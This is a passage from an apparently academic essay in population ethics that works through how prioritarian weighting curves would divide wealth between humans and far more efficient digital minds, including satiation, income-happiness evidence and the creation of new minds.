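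This fits badly with Lumer's objection to leximin, which is that a gain to the better off should win if it is sufficiently larger or goes to sufficiently more people. On his illustrative curve, no gain to a single person at 1, even an infinite one, could make up for a loss of more than 0.07 to a person at 0.5. The case hardly arises among humans, because nobody can rise far above 1 and gains to more people can still outweigh the loss, but it could arise with a digital mind, which could rise far above 1.

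### Weights that level off

A planner can avoid that result by using a weight that falls towards some level above zero. Let the weight start at 1 for someone at zero and fall towards 0.01, for example as

0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−0.02 × w).

This curve is prioritarian because the weight never stops falling, but no one's weight is ever more than 100 times anyone else's. If k is 1,000, the human can never have the stronger claim, so the digital mind gets everything, just as it would under utilitarianism. If k is 50, the human gets about 35 of the 100 units. She would also get about 35 if there were a million units to divide, because once she has about 35, her weight is less than 50 times the digital mind's.

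The result is less harsh for the human if the weight has no upper limit near zero. She then keeps some fixed amount at any k, as in the top row of the first table, where she gets 3.2 units however rich the two become.

One argument for such curves is that a very well-off being's happiness should never count for almost nothing. A planner who uses one will always accept a loss to the worse off for a large enough gain to the better off, as Lumer asks in his argument against leximin. But Lumer rejects curves with straight stretches, where the weight stays nearly constant, because he thinks priority should decline smoothly. He also thinks that mixtures of a steep curve with a straight line do rather badly. To rule out straight stretches, he requires the weight to fall by at least some minimum amount per unit. This works on a scale from 0 to 1, but on an unlimited scale the weight would eventually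 turn negative. Every prioritarian curve on an unlimited scale must get straighter at the top, so Lumer's test can't rule out a weight that levels off there.

### How much one person can lose for another

In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) propose a test that bears on very high levels of advantage. Ana and Ben start out equally well off, and Ben's level then rises without limit. The question is how far Ana's level could fall before the outcome became worse than the starting point. Fleurbaey and Zambrano frame the test in terms of income, but note that it applies to any measure of advantage that allows comparisons between people.

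The share depends on whether the priority curve has a ceiling. If the moral value of Ben's life can grow without limit, it can eventually make up for anything that Ana loses. Atkinson curves have no ceiling when γ is 1 or less, so Ana can lose everything. When γ is above 1, she always keeps at least the fraction 2^(1/(1−γ)) of her starting level, which is a quarter at γ = 1.5, half at γ = 2 and about 71% at γ = 3. On a Kolm–Pollak curve, she can lose at most a fixed amount, ln 2 / α, which is about 35 units at α = 0.02. Someone at 100 then keeps at least 65, but someone at 30 can lose everything, which Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider a serious disadvantage. If the weight levels off above zero, Ana has no guaranteed minimum, because Ben's life keeps adding value at a steady minimum rate.

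Fleurbaey and Zambrano find complete sacrifice hard to defend and conclude that γ must be above 1. This rules out even γ = 1, at which a planner would give the human half of the wealth when k is 1,000 but would also accept the human's near-total ruin if the digital mind gained enough from it. With γ above 1, the protection shrinks as the number of beneficiaries grows. At γ = 2, Ana is guaranteed to keep at least half if one Ben benefits and a third if two do. By the same reasoning, she is guaranteed only about a thousandth if a thousand do.

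People's judgements about γ may depend on how the question is framed. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that γ = 2 sounds extreme when described as taking four dollars from someone to give one to a person half as rich, but modest when described as a rule that nobody may be pushed below half of her starting level to make another person rich. They suspect that people would favour a higher γ if asked about sacrifice. If judgements about γ shift this easily in cases involving only humans, they are a weak guide to how a planner should treat beings at level 50,000.

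The pair also propose a new family, designed to protect a larger fraction of what Ana has when she is poor. It has a minimum level, c, and its own steepness. With c at 1 and that steepness at 2, someone at level 4 keeps at least half, while someone at 100 keeps at least a tenth. At high levels of well-being, the weight falls by only slightly more than 1% for each 1% rise in well-being. In the two-party case, the human would get about 83% of 100 units and about 65% of 100 million, and her share would keep falling slowly towards half as the total grew. A planner who adopted this family out of concern for poor humans would also commit herself to a nearly even split with a digital mind in a very rich world.

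### What a wrong split costs

Since nobody knows which curve is right, it helps to know how much using the wrong one would matter. We can measure this by asking how much wealth, divided in the best way, would be as good as the whole stock divided in the wrong way.

In the logarithmic case, γ = 1, adding up logarithms ranks divisions in the same order as multiplying the two amounts of wealth. Suppose the human gets 0.01 of a unit and the digital mind gets the other 99.99 of the 100 units, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The product is almost exactly 1. The best division of 2 units, 1 for each party, also has a product of 1, so the compromise is only about as good as the best division of 2% of the resources.

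The next table gives the corresponding figures for other splits and other Atkinson curves, with k still at 1,000.

| Share given to the human | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 90% | 92% | 60% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 53% | 100% | 53% |
| 97% | 3% | 4% | 34% | 100% |

A square-root prioritarian thinks the best share for the human is 0.1% of the wealth, but she considers giving the human 0.01% nearly as good. At γ = 2, giving the human 0.01% is as bad as throwing away 99.99% of the wealth and dividing the remainder well.

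For a utilitarian, raising the human share from 0.01% to 10% is about as bad as losing a tenth of the resources. For a prioritarian with γ = 1, the same change is as good as a thirtyfold increase in wealth, and with γ = 2 it is as good as a thousandfold increase. A planner who is unsure whether γ is nearer to ½ or to 2 therefore has a strong reason to give the human more than a token share.

Under any priority curve, including those outside the Atkinson family, an even split is at least as good as the best division of half the resources. If the planner had only 50 units, neither party could get more than 50. An even split of 100 units gives each of them 50, so each is at least as well off. The same is true of two groups. Similarly, giving humans 10% and digital minds 90% is at least as good as the best division of a tenth of the resources. These guarantees limit the damage from a mistake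 about the curve, but they don't make an even split the right choice, since half of an astronomical fortune is a great deal to give up.

### Which γ makes a given share best?

The share formula also works in reverse. If q is the humans' wealth divided by the digital minds' wealth, and n is the number of digital minds per human, the division is best at

γ = ln k / (ln k − ln(n × q)).

For a 10% human share with one digital mind per human, q is 1/9, and γ comes to 6.91/(6.91 + 2.20), or about 0.76.

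That share is one of three minimum levels for humanity that Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest. They consider the arguments for all three plausible, but weaker as the levels become more ambitious. The most modest level is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of developing into something posthuman. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe. The most ambitious is that the humans who already exist should control a significant fraction of those resources, such as 10%, spread broadly among them.

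If each of eight billion people gets a quadrillionth of everything, together they get 0.0008% of it. With k at 1,000, these shares would be best at the following values of γ.

| Share for humans as a group | 1 digital mind per human | 1,000 per human | 1,000,000 per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% (a quadrillionth each) | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 3.1 | None |

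If there are as many humans as digital minds, even a 10% share for humans requires only a mild priority for the worse off. If there are a million digital minds per human, no priority for the worse off, however strong, can justify that share, because humans would end up better off than the digital minds. Someone who still wanted humans to have 10% would need a different reason, such as a bargain or humans' right to what they already own. Bostrom and Shulman do not derive their figures from prioritarianism, and their 10% refers to control of resources, which humans might use partly to benefit others.

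No single γ corresponds to a fantastically good life, because such a life is a level of well-being and an Atkinson planner gives humans a percentage of the wealth. That percentage may fall short of the level in a poor world and far exceed it in a rich one. Sufficientism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a rival to prioritarianism, is a closer match. A sufficientist gives absolute priority to people below some threshold and is a utilitarian about gains above it. If the threshold is 30 units of well-being, she gives the human 30 of the 100 units of wealth and the digital mind the other 70, and she would still give the human 30 if there were 10,000 units.

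The encyclopedia also describes a hybrid that keeps the threshold but gives priority to the worse off above it too. In the two-party case, a planner using this hybrid would stop at 30 for the human with the square-root curve but continue to 97 with γ = 2. A drawback of both views is that the smallest loss to someone just below the threshold outweighs any gain to any number of people above it.

### A separate curve for each being

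So far, everyone has had the same curve. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that the steepness might vary from one being to another. His main theory concerns what an agent or community has reason to care about. It multiplies each being's well-being by that being's "connectedness", roughly the share of the agent's or community's identity that only that being carries, through memories, relationships and values. An appendix adds an optional prioritarian version, which applies an isoelastic curve to well-being before multiplying by connectedness. This is the Atkinson curve, with a parameter p in place of γ.

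Hendrycks uses p to measure how hard it would be to replace someone. A digital clone with a full backup has a p near 0, so its well-being counts as it would under utilitarianism. A spouse, the only doctor in a rural town or the last speaker of a language has a high p. At p = 1 the curve is logarithmic and falls towards minus infinity as well-being approaches zero. Hendrycks compares this to an absolute right, since no finite gain to others who are already well off could make up for destroying a person with p = 1.

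This works poorly as a rule for dividing wealth, even though it seems to protect humans, who have no backups. If the human has p = 2 and the digital clone has p = 0, and both are equally connected to whoever is deciding, the human's weight falls as she gains, while each unit of the clone's well-being keeps a weight of 1 however well off it becomes. With k at 1,000, the human's claim is stronger only until she reaches about 0.03 units of well-being, and the clone gets the rest of the wealth. If both had p = 2, she would get 97%. A high p gives extra weight to someone close to ruin, but it reduces her weight once she has more than one unit of well-being.

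Hendrycks then extends the curve to cover suffering, and adds 1 to every positive level of well-being so that the two parts join. With this change, the human's weight is above 1 only if her well-being is negative, so she gets nothing whenever k is above 1. The change also removes the absolute right. At p = 1, reducing a person's well-being from 100 to zero now counts as a loss of ln 101, or about 4.6, which five more units of well-being for an equally connected clone would outweigh.

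In Eigenism, protection for humans therefore has to come from connectedness. Hendrycks imagines the mayor of Chicago deciding whether to sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. He says the mayor should refuse because the machine has no ties to the city, a reason that doesn't depend on the shape of the priority curve. A digital mind with close ties to the community would be harder to refuse. Hendrycks roughly estimates that, for a typical person, a spouse has a connectedness of 0.093 and a deeply trusted AI companion has 0.070. A thousandfold advantage in efficiency would easily outweigh that difference.

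A prioritarian couldn't adopt this scheme in any case, because she must treat individuals impartially, and the scheme would give two people at the same level different weights if one were easier to replace. Hendrycks doubts that his theory needs the addition, partly because relieving severe suffering is usually much easier than endlessly raising extreme joy. Resources would therefore tend to go to the worse off anyway, although super-beneficiaries, if they existed, would be an exception.

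## What if humans can benefit from only so much wealth?

The divisions worked out so far assume that a human's thousandth unit of wealth does her as much good as her first, but few people would expect this to be true for them. Shulman and Bostrom write that human biology sets practical limits on how long we can live, how much joy we can feel and how much we can benefit from extra resources. Boredom and tolerance dull repeated pleasures, and not everyone can enjoy high status because it requires outranking others. If these limits hold, a human could come close to the best life available to her with a tiny share of an enormous fortune.

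Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. If more wealth would add nothing to a human's life, there is no benefit to weight, so they have no reason to give it to her, however high her priority.

### Three ways to reach a ceiling

Suppose that human well-being, w, can never exceed 100. There is one digital mind per human, and it still gets 1,000 units of well-being from every unit of wealth, without limit. To represent a very rich future, let there be a trillion (10^12) units of wealth per human. The human's wealth is r, and her well-being might depend on it in one of three ways.

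With a hard ceiling, she gains steadily until she has one unit of wealth, which takes her to 100, and then gains nothing more. With a fast approach,

w = 100 × (1 − e^(−r)),

so each further unit of wealth closes about 63% of the remaining gap. She is at 63 with one unit and above 99 with five. With a slow approach,

w = 100 × r / (r + 1),

so she is at 50 with one unit and needs 99 units to reach 99. From then on, halving the gap takes about twice the wealth. On all three curves her first sliver of wealth brings well-being at a rate of 100 per unit, so the digital mind starts out only ten times as efficient as she is. Its advantage grows as she nears the ceiling.

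As before, the best division is the one at which a little more wealth would do as much moral good for one party as for the other. In the fast approach with γ = 2, the human's priority weight near the ceiling is about 100^−2 and another unit of wealth adds well-being at a rate of 100 × e^(−r), so the strength of her claim is e^(−r)/100. The digital mind has almost the whole trillion, which puts its well-being at 10^15 and the strength of its claim at 1,000 × (10^15)^−2, or 10^−27. The two claims are equal when e^(−r) is 10^−25, so r is about 58.

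On the slow curve with γ = 2, the human's claim is about 0.01/r², and the digital mind's is 0.001 divided by the square of its wealth. The two claims are equal when the human has √10 (about 3.16) times as much wealth as the digital mind, or 76% of the total.

| Steepness γ | Hard ceiling | Fast approach | Slow approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarianism) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 unit | 13 units | 560 units |
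| 1 | 1 unit | 28 units | 1 million units (one millionth) |
| 1.5 | 1 unit | 43 units | 1.8 billion units (0.2%) |
| 2 | 1 unit | 58 units | 760 billion units (76%) |

If human welfare has a hard ceiling, how steeply a planner favors the worse off hardly matters. Any planner with γ above about 0.08 gives the human exactly one unit, and so does a follower of leximin. The result barely changes if welfare instead approaches its ceiling quickly, because 58 units out of a trillion is still a tiny share. A prioritarian can end up giving humans most of the wealth only if welfare approaches its ceiling slowly.

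### Two curves flattening at once

The slow curve allows such large shares because the human's share depends on which falls faster as wealth grows, her benefit from each extra unit or the digital mind's priority weight. Near her ceiling, her well-being is no longer rising much, so her own priority weight has practically stopped falling. Her claim weakens because each unit of wealth adds less. The digital mind keeps gaining 1,000 units of well-being from each unit of wealth, and its claim weakens because its priority weight falls.

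On the slow curve, a 1% rise in the human's wealth cuts the benefit of further wealth by about 2%. A 1% rise in the digital mind's wealth cuts its weight by γ per cent. If γ is below 2, the value of giving more to the human falls faster than the value of giving more to the digital mind, so her share shrinks towards zero as the world gets richer. If γ is above 2, her share grows towards the whole, and at γ = 3 she gets 99.998% of the trillion. If γ is exactly 2, she keeps 76% at any high level of wealth. When human benefit had no ceiling, the turning point was at γ = 1 and concerned the digital mind's efficiency. Here it concerns total wealth, and its position depends on how quickly humans satiate.

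The fast approach leaves humans a vanishing share only because the weight on an Atkinson curve falls fairly slowly at high levels. On the Kolm–Pollak curve with α = 0.02, a single unit of wealth, or 1,000 units of well-being, cuts the digital mind's weight by a factor of e^20. On the fast curve, the human has to receive 20 units of wealth before the benefit she gets from more wealth falls as far. She therefore ends up with about 95% of the total on the fast curve, and with all but three units on the slow curve. If the priority weight instead levels off at a hundredth of its starting value, as on one of the curves considered earlier, the human on the slow curve gets just under one unit of wealth, even in a world with a trillion units per head. Her well-being stops at about 49, less than halfway to the highest level she could reach.

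### What a share is worth to a human

Satiation changes how Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01% of resources, compares with the best division. Without satiation, and with one digital mind per human, that share was best at a γ of about 0.43 and far too small at γ = 1. On the slow curve, it is best at a γ of about 1.3. At γ = 1 it is now too large, because a planner would give the human a million units and the compromise gives her a hundred million.

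At γ = 2 the compromise still gives the human only 0.01% of the wealth rather than 76%, but she would hardly notice the difference. With a hundred million units of wealth, she is a millionth of a unit of well-being short of her ceiling. By the measure used earlier, giving her so little is as bad as throwing away 99.98% of the wealth and dividing the rest well. Yet the planner would consider raising her share from 0.01% to 76% no better than raising a human at level 99 by a millionth of a unit. Both statements are true because, on this curve, additional wealth at this scale adds almost nothing to the moral value of either life. An obvious objection to steep priority is that it spends three-quarters of all wealth on such a small gain.

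A larger digital population also lowers a human's well-being much less if she satiates than if she doesn't, even though it still reduces her share of the wealth. Suppose a million digital minds share the trillion units with each human. At γ = 1, she gets about 1,000 units instead of a million, but her well-being still reaches 99.9. At γ = 2, her share falls from 76% to about 0.0003%, and her well-being falls by only about 0.00003.

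All this depends on total wealth being enormous. If there were only two units per human and no way to make more, each human would be far below her ceiling on the slow curve, and dividing the wealth would again mean a real sacrifice for someone.

### When digital minds fill up too

Digital minds may also be able to benefit from only so much wealth, since extra speed gets more expensive near the limits of the technology. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, expects this rise in expense only at speeds far above a human's.

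Suppose a digital mind's ceiling is 100,000, a thousand times the human one, and both approach their ceilings on the slow curve. The human share is 3% at γ = 0, 15% at γ = ½, 50% at γ = 1 and 97% at γ = 2. Even a utilitarian (γ = 0) leaves the human 30 billion units, because the digital mind would gain little from them. If both approach their ceilings on the fast curve, every planner with γ between 0 and 2 splits the trillion units in half, to within about seven units. If both ceilings are hard, some of the wealth is left over and benefits neither of them.

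Under each of these divisions, the human's welfare stays near 100 and the digital mind's stays near 100,000, and no transfer of wealth can make them equally well off. A prioritarian would still want to improve the human's life if something other than wealth could do it.

### Does human happiness level off with income?

Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether more money eventually stops improving human well-being. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Their survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, so it could not measure how happy a happy person was. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) instead contacted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and asked how they felt on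 a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across 1.7 million answers, average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain, both below and above $80,000. The sample was not representative, though its spread of incomes closely matched the census.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers 2023) reports that the plateau was real but confined to the least happy 15 to 20% of people, whose happiness stopped rising at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above that income than below it. The three suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical depression. This is awkward for prioritarians, because the people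 with the heaviest priority weight seem to be the first to stop benefiting. The pattern below $100,000 fits their view better, because the unhappiest people's happiness rises most steeply with income in that range.

Other data do show a plateau. In *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, Germain (2024) finds that life satisfaction stops rising at about €30,000 a year in France, €40,000 in Germany and €45,000 in the United Kingdom. In Australia and the United States, it levels off only partially, and at higher incomes.

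Most of this evidence compares richer people with poorer ones, so it can't show that money caused the differences in well-being, but lotteries come closer to an experiment. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than matched players, and the effect had not faded after a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

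There is little evidence about happiness at the top of the income scale, because few researchers have surveyed the very rich. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues cite a single earlier sample of 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list, each worth over $125 million, who were only somewhat happier than average earners living nearby. Killingsworth compared more than 33,000 working Americans with two groups of rich people from earlier studies, one of millionaires from several countries and one from the Forbes list of the 400 wealthiest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, life satisfaction averaged just above 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 in the wealthy groups. Killingsworth told CBS News that it was "hard to say" whether happiness eventually levels off.

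### From surveys to a trillionfold fortune

*The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) has the widest coverage, with answers from 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Respondents rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Other things equal, a doubling of income was associated with a rating about 0.3 points higher. Only 1% of the sample had household incomes above $75,000, adjusted for household size, and only 0.1% had incomes above $372,600.

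A gain of 0.3 points per doubling of income can't continue indefinitely, because the ladder ends at 10. The average in high-income countries is 6.7, so eleven doublings, or roughly a two-thousandfold rise in income, would take the average person to the top. A trillionfold rise is about forty doublings and would take her to nearly 19. At high enough incomes, either each doubling must add less than 0.3 points or the ladder must stop measuring how much wealth benefits people.

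Such a bend would be hard to detect in advance. In high-income countries, 0.3 points is about a tenth of the distance from the average to the top of the scale. If each doubling of income closes the same fraction of the remaining distance, the next doubling would add 0.27 points instead of 0.3, a difference that survey data could easily miss. The bounded and unbounded curves look much alike over the incomes people have today.

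The choice of curve matters to a prioritarian. If human well-being has no ceiling and grows with the logarithm of wealth, for instance as 10 × ln(1 + r), a planner with γ = 1 gives the human about 4% of the trillion units, compared with one millionth on the slow curve. At γ = 2 the human gets over 99.99% instead of 76%. On the bounded curve that fits the ladder data, people approach the ceiling much more slowly than in any of the three cases in the table, so the turning point is at a γ of about 1.1 instead of 2.

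The same two curves give a rough check on Shulman and Bostrom's judgement that their compromise would be over 90% as desirable for humans as having everything. If total wealth grows a millionfold, as in the earlier example, the bounded curve moves people from 6.7 on the ladder to about 8.2 under the compromise and 9.5 if they get everything, which makes the compromise 87% as good. If wealth grows a trillionfold, the figure is 98%. On the unbounded curve, it is only 69% after millionfold growth. The judgement is therefore reasonable if there is a ceiling on how much humans can benefit from wealth or if growth is vast enough, provided that a ladder score measures well-being and that the income causes the gain, neither of which is certain.

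People may also benefit less when everyone becomes richer than when they become richer than others. Oparina and colleagues found no significant link between economic growth and rising well-being within high-income countries, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes one proposed explanation, that people judge their incomes by comparison with others'. If so, a general increase in human wealth would improve well-being less than comparisons between individuals suggest. Nobody knows whether humans would compare themselves with digital minds.

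### Raising the ceiling

Surveys measure what people can buy today, but someone with a trillion times today's wealth could pay for things that don't yet exist, including changes to her own capacity for well-being. Shulman and Bostrom note that enhanced or uploaded humans might partly share some of the digital minds' advantages. They expect altering a biological human to cost more than designing a new digital mind, because the changes may require brain surgery or elaborate drug treatment. They also warn that radical changes could destroy a person's identity or parts of human nature that we value. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation of a human brain could be conscious and that the person emulated would survive in it, much as someone survives a coma. An uploaded human could then pay to run faster and keep buying experience, just as a digital mind can.

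Suppose an upgrade costs a million units of wealth and lets the human get 1,000 units of well-being from each unit of wealth, as the digital mind does. Because the two are then equally efficient, every prioritarian splits the remaining wealth evenly between them. On the slow curve, a square-root planner gives the enhanced human about half a trillion units, compared with 560 without the upgrade. A utilitarian wouldn't pay for the upgrade, because the digital mind already gets as much well-being from each unit of wealth as the enhanced human would. If the upgrade made the human only a tenth as efficient as the digital mind, the human's share would be 9% at γ = ½, 50% at γ = 1 and 76% at γ = 2.

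Prioritarians would give up a large share of all wealth for a full upgrade. At γ = ½, they would give up just under half. At γ = 1, they rank divisions by the product of the two parties' well-being. Without the upgrade, this product is 100 times 10^15, or 10^17. With it, the two parties are equally efficient and reach the same product at about 316 million each, which takes only 632,000 units of wealth in total. The planner would therefore spend up to the rest of the trillion units on the upgrade.

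The small shares in the table hold only while the ceiling on how much wealth humans can benefit from stays fixed. Bostrom and Shulman's most modest minimum for humanity includes both a fantastically good life and the option to become posthuman, and the option could cost far more than the life. A planner who pays for it also has to be confident that the person survives the change, because otherwise the planner would be ending one life and starting another.

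## What if the wealth can create new digital minds?

The earlier divisions are based on a population that stays the same whatever the planner does, so wealth given to digital minds can only make existing ones better off, which gives further gains to them less priority weight. A planner who can create digital minds can avoid that decline. Once the existing minds are doing well, she can spend the next unit of wealth on a new one that has nothing yet.

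Shulman and Bostrom expect new digital minds to be cheap to create. Anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in several centuries. They separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from that of how to treat those that already exist. The two questions are linked for a prioritarian, because how she shares wealth with digital minds depends on how many there are and how well off they are.

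### Ten digital minds for one human

The philosopher Frank Hong argues that nearly every theory that ranks populations purely by well-being favours replacing humanity. He supposes that the resources sustaining one happy human could instead sustain ten digital minds, each with 100 times her well-being. Under a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, a population with those ten minds in place of the human is better than the original. So 99 humans and ten digital minds are better than 100 humans, 98 humans and twenty digital minds are better still, and so on. After a hundred steps, there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If "better than" is transitive, this population is better than all the others.

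Hong thinks an ordinary prioritarian has to agree. On the square-root curve, a human at level 100 contributes 10 to the sum, while ten digital minds at level 10,000 contribute 100 each, or 1,000 in total. Moral value rises only a hundredfold while well-being rises a thousandfold, but that is still an improvement. However fast the priority weight falls, each digital mind contributes more than the human, and there are ten of them. A prioritarian could object only if she thought the digital minds' lives were not good enough to be worth adding. Hong himself rejects the principle and proposes giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals.

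The argument works on these assumptions, but it compares a population that includes the human with one in which she never exists. That comparison is right for a choice about who should be born next century but wrong for a choice about people alive today. If a planner diverts a living woman's resources to digital minds, her worse life still counts in the sum. As before, a planner with an Atkinson curve and any γ above zero never leaves existing humans with nothing, but may leave them very little. How little depends on what kind of digital minds the planner could build instead.

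### Many modest minds or one ecstatic one

Suppose a planner has 100 units of wealth to spend on new digital minds. Each mind costs one unit to set up, and every further unit spent on it gives it 1,000 units of well-being.

| Number of minds | Each mind's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 315 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 949 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,581 |
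| 90 | 111 | 10,000 | 949 |

A utilitarian builds one mind, because every extra mind uses up a unit of wealth that could have bought well-being. A square-root prioritarian builds fifty, although together they have only about half as much well-being as the utilitarian's one mind. If minds cost nothing to set up, she would keep spreading the wealth over more of them until each had almost nothing.

The best amount to spend on each mind follows a simple rule. Let F be the set-up cost and r_s the further spending on each mind. If γ is below 1 and any life with positive well-being is worth adding, a mind's moral value is proportional to r_s^(1−γ). A 1% rise in r_s therefore raises its value by (1−γ) per cent. It also raises the total cost of the mind, F + r_s, by r_s/(F + r_s) per cent. The planner gets the most value for her wealth when these two percentages are equal, which happens at

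r_s = F × (1−γ)/γ.

At γ = ½, she spends as much on a mind's well-being as on setting it up. At γ = 0.1, she spends nine times as much on its well-being as on setting it up, and at γ = 0.9, a ninth as much. The efficiency ratio, k, does not appear in the formula, so a more efficient kind of mind gets the same wealth and ends up better off.

When copying minds is cheap, each mind is less happy. If setting up a mind costs only a thousandth of a unit, the square-root planner spends another thousandth on its well-being, which reaches only level 1 when k is 1,000. A planner who decides how many minds to create therefore partly chooses the gap in well-being that gives humans priority.

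Planners may also be able to choose how large each mind is. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows faster than cost as minds get larger, a few giant minds produce the most total welfare, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds do. For prioritarians to favor giants, welfare must grow faster still. Leaving set-up costs aside, a square-root planner would build them only if doubling a mind's cost more than quadrupled its welfare. At γ = 1 or above, no fixed multiple per doubling would lead the planner to keep enlarging one mind forever.

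A huge population of poor or short-lived digital minds could arise even if neither prioritarians nor anyone else planned it. Shulman and Bostrom describe how competition among mass-produced minds could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine. Companies might also delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware.

### Where a new life starts to count

When γ is below 1, a life at zero well-being has zero moral value, so zero is a natural point from which to measure what a new life adds. When γ is 1 or more, moral value falls to minus infinity as well-being approaches zero, so measuring from zero would make every new life with positive well-being infinitely valuable.

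Using the raw scores doesn't work either. At γ = 2 the score is −1/w, which is always negative, so creating a blissful mind at level 1,000 would make the world worse. At γ = 1 the score is ln w, which is positive only above level 1, so the verdict depends on the unit of measurement. Creating a mind that enjoys six good months makes the world worse if the unit is a year of good life (level 0.5), but better if the unit is a month (level 6).

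The planner therefore has to choose a critical level, L, the level of well-being above which adding a life makes an outcome better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the prioritarian version of this idea, which scores each outcome as

[g(w₁) − g(L)] + [g(w₂) − g(L)] + … + [g(w_N) − g(L)].

Adding a life above the critical level L raises the score, adding one below L lowers it, and adding one exactly at L makes no difference. In a fixed population, the subtraction lowers every outcome's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking, and the earlier results didn't need a critical level.

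### A fixed amount for each human

The planner can divide wealth between existing humans and digital minds that have yet to be created. Suppose the millionth mind costs as much to create as the first. Because prioritarianism satisfies separability, the millionth mind's life also adds as much moral value as the first one's. Each extra unit of wealth spent on creating minds of the best kind then adds the same amount of moral value, V.

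A human's claim to wealth still weakens as she gets better off. She should receive wealth until another unit would do only V worth of good in her hands, which means until

g'(r_h) = V.

Total wealth does not appear in this equation, so each human gets a fixed amount and everything else goes into new minds. As wealth grows, the human share tends to zero. This holds for every γ, and also outside the Atkinson family whenever k is above 1 and creating minds is worth something.

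Take γ = 2, a set-up cost of 1, k = 1,000 and a critical level of 1. A digital mind at level w_s adds 1 − 1/w_s to the score and costs 1 + w_s/1,000 units of wealth. The planner wants the largest possible value per unit of cost, and she gets it when

w_s² − 2w_s − 1,000 = 0,

which gives w_s = 1 + √1,001, or about 33. Each mind costs about 1.03 units, nearly all of it for set-up, and V comes to about 0.94. A human with r_h units has a weight of 1/r_h², which falls to 0.94 when she has about 1.03 units.

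So each human gets 1.03 units, whether there are a hundred units per human or a trillion. The digital minds are about 32 times better off than each human, the same gap as when there was only one digital mind and the human got 97% of the wealth. The next table keeps the other assumptions and varies γ.

| Steepness γ | Each digital mind's well-being | Each human's wealth | Human share of 100 units per human | Human share with one digital mind and no way to create more |
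|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,065 | 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 226 | 0.23 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 33 | 1.03 | 1.0% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 1.3% | 99.6% |

Giving more priority to the worse off soon stops helping the human. As γ grows without limit, her wealth falls from its peak towards 1, the critical level. A planner with a very high γ creates minds that are barely above the critical level and hardly better off than the human.

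The efficiency of digital minds also matters little at γ = 2. Raising k from a thousand to a million lowers the human's wealth only from 1.03 to 1.001. For very large k, her wealth approaches the square root of F × L, so she is protected by the cost of creating a mind and the standard a life must meet to be worth creating. If setting up a mind cost 100 units instead of one, she would get about 10.

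A higher critical level also helps the human, but she still ends up below that level. Suppose that one unit of well-being is a year of good life and that the critical level is 50. The human then gets about 9 units, so the planner leaves her with a life far worse than any the planner would be willing to create. For the human to reach level 80, setting up a digital mind would have to cost about 123 units, which is more than she receives.

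These figures are even worse for adults, because prioritarians usually apply priority to lifetime well-being. Someone who has already had nine good years is past the point where the planner stops giving. To avoid this, a prioritarian could apply priority only to future well-being, or appeal to rights, which the ranking of outcomes leaves out.

With a fixed population, even a tiny share of an enormous economy could make humans rich. When wealth can create new minds, growth funds more minds instead of making humans richer. This holds even if human well-being has a low ceiling. On the slowly flattening curve used earlier, the planner in the γ = 2 example, with its critical level of 1, would give each human only about a tenth of a unit, even with a trillion units available per human. Each human would then have a well-being level of 9 out of a possible 100.

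The result depends on being able to add minds at a constant cost. If there were room for only a million digital minds per human, the planner would create that many and then divide any further wealth as in a fixed population, so each human's wealth would start to grow again. A legal limit on creating minds would have the same effect. Shulman and Bostrom think such limits might be acceptable for digital minds if we would accept them for humans who could have a baby every few minutes.

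### More lives and less well-being

A planner who would rather have fifty minds with 50,000 units of well-being between them than one mind with 99,000 faces a well-known objection. Parfit observed that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, total utilitarians must prefer some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Holtug (2007) argues in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* that prioritarians are in a worse position because they must accept a Super-repugnant Conclusion, on which the larger population can be better even if its total well-being is lower.

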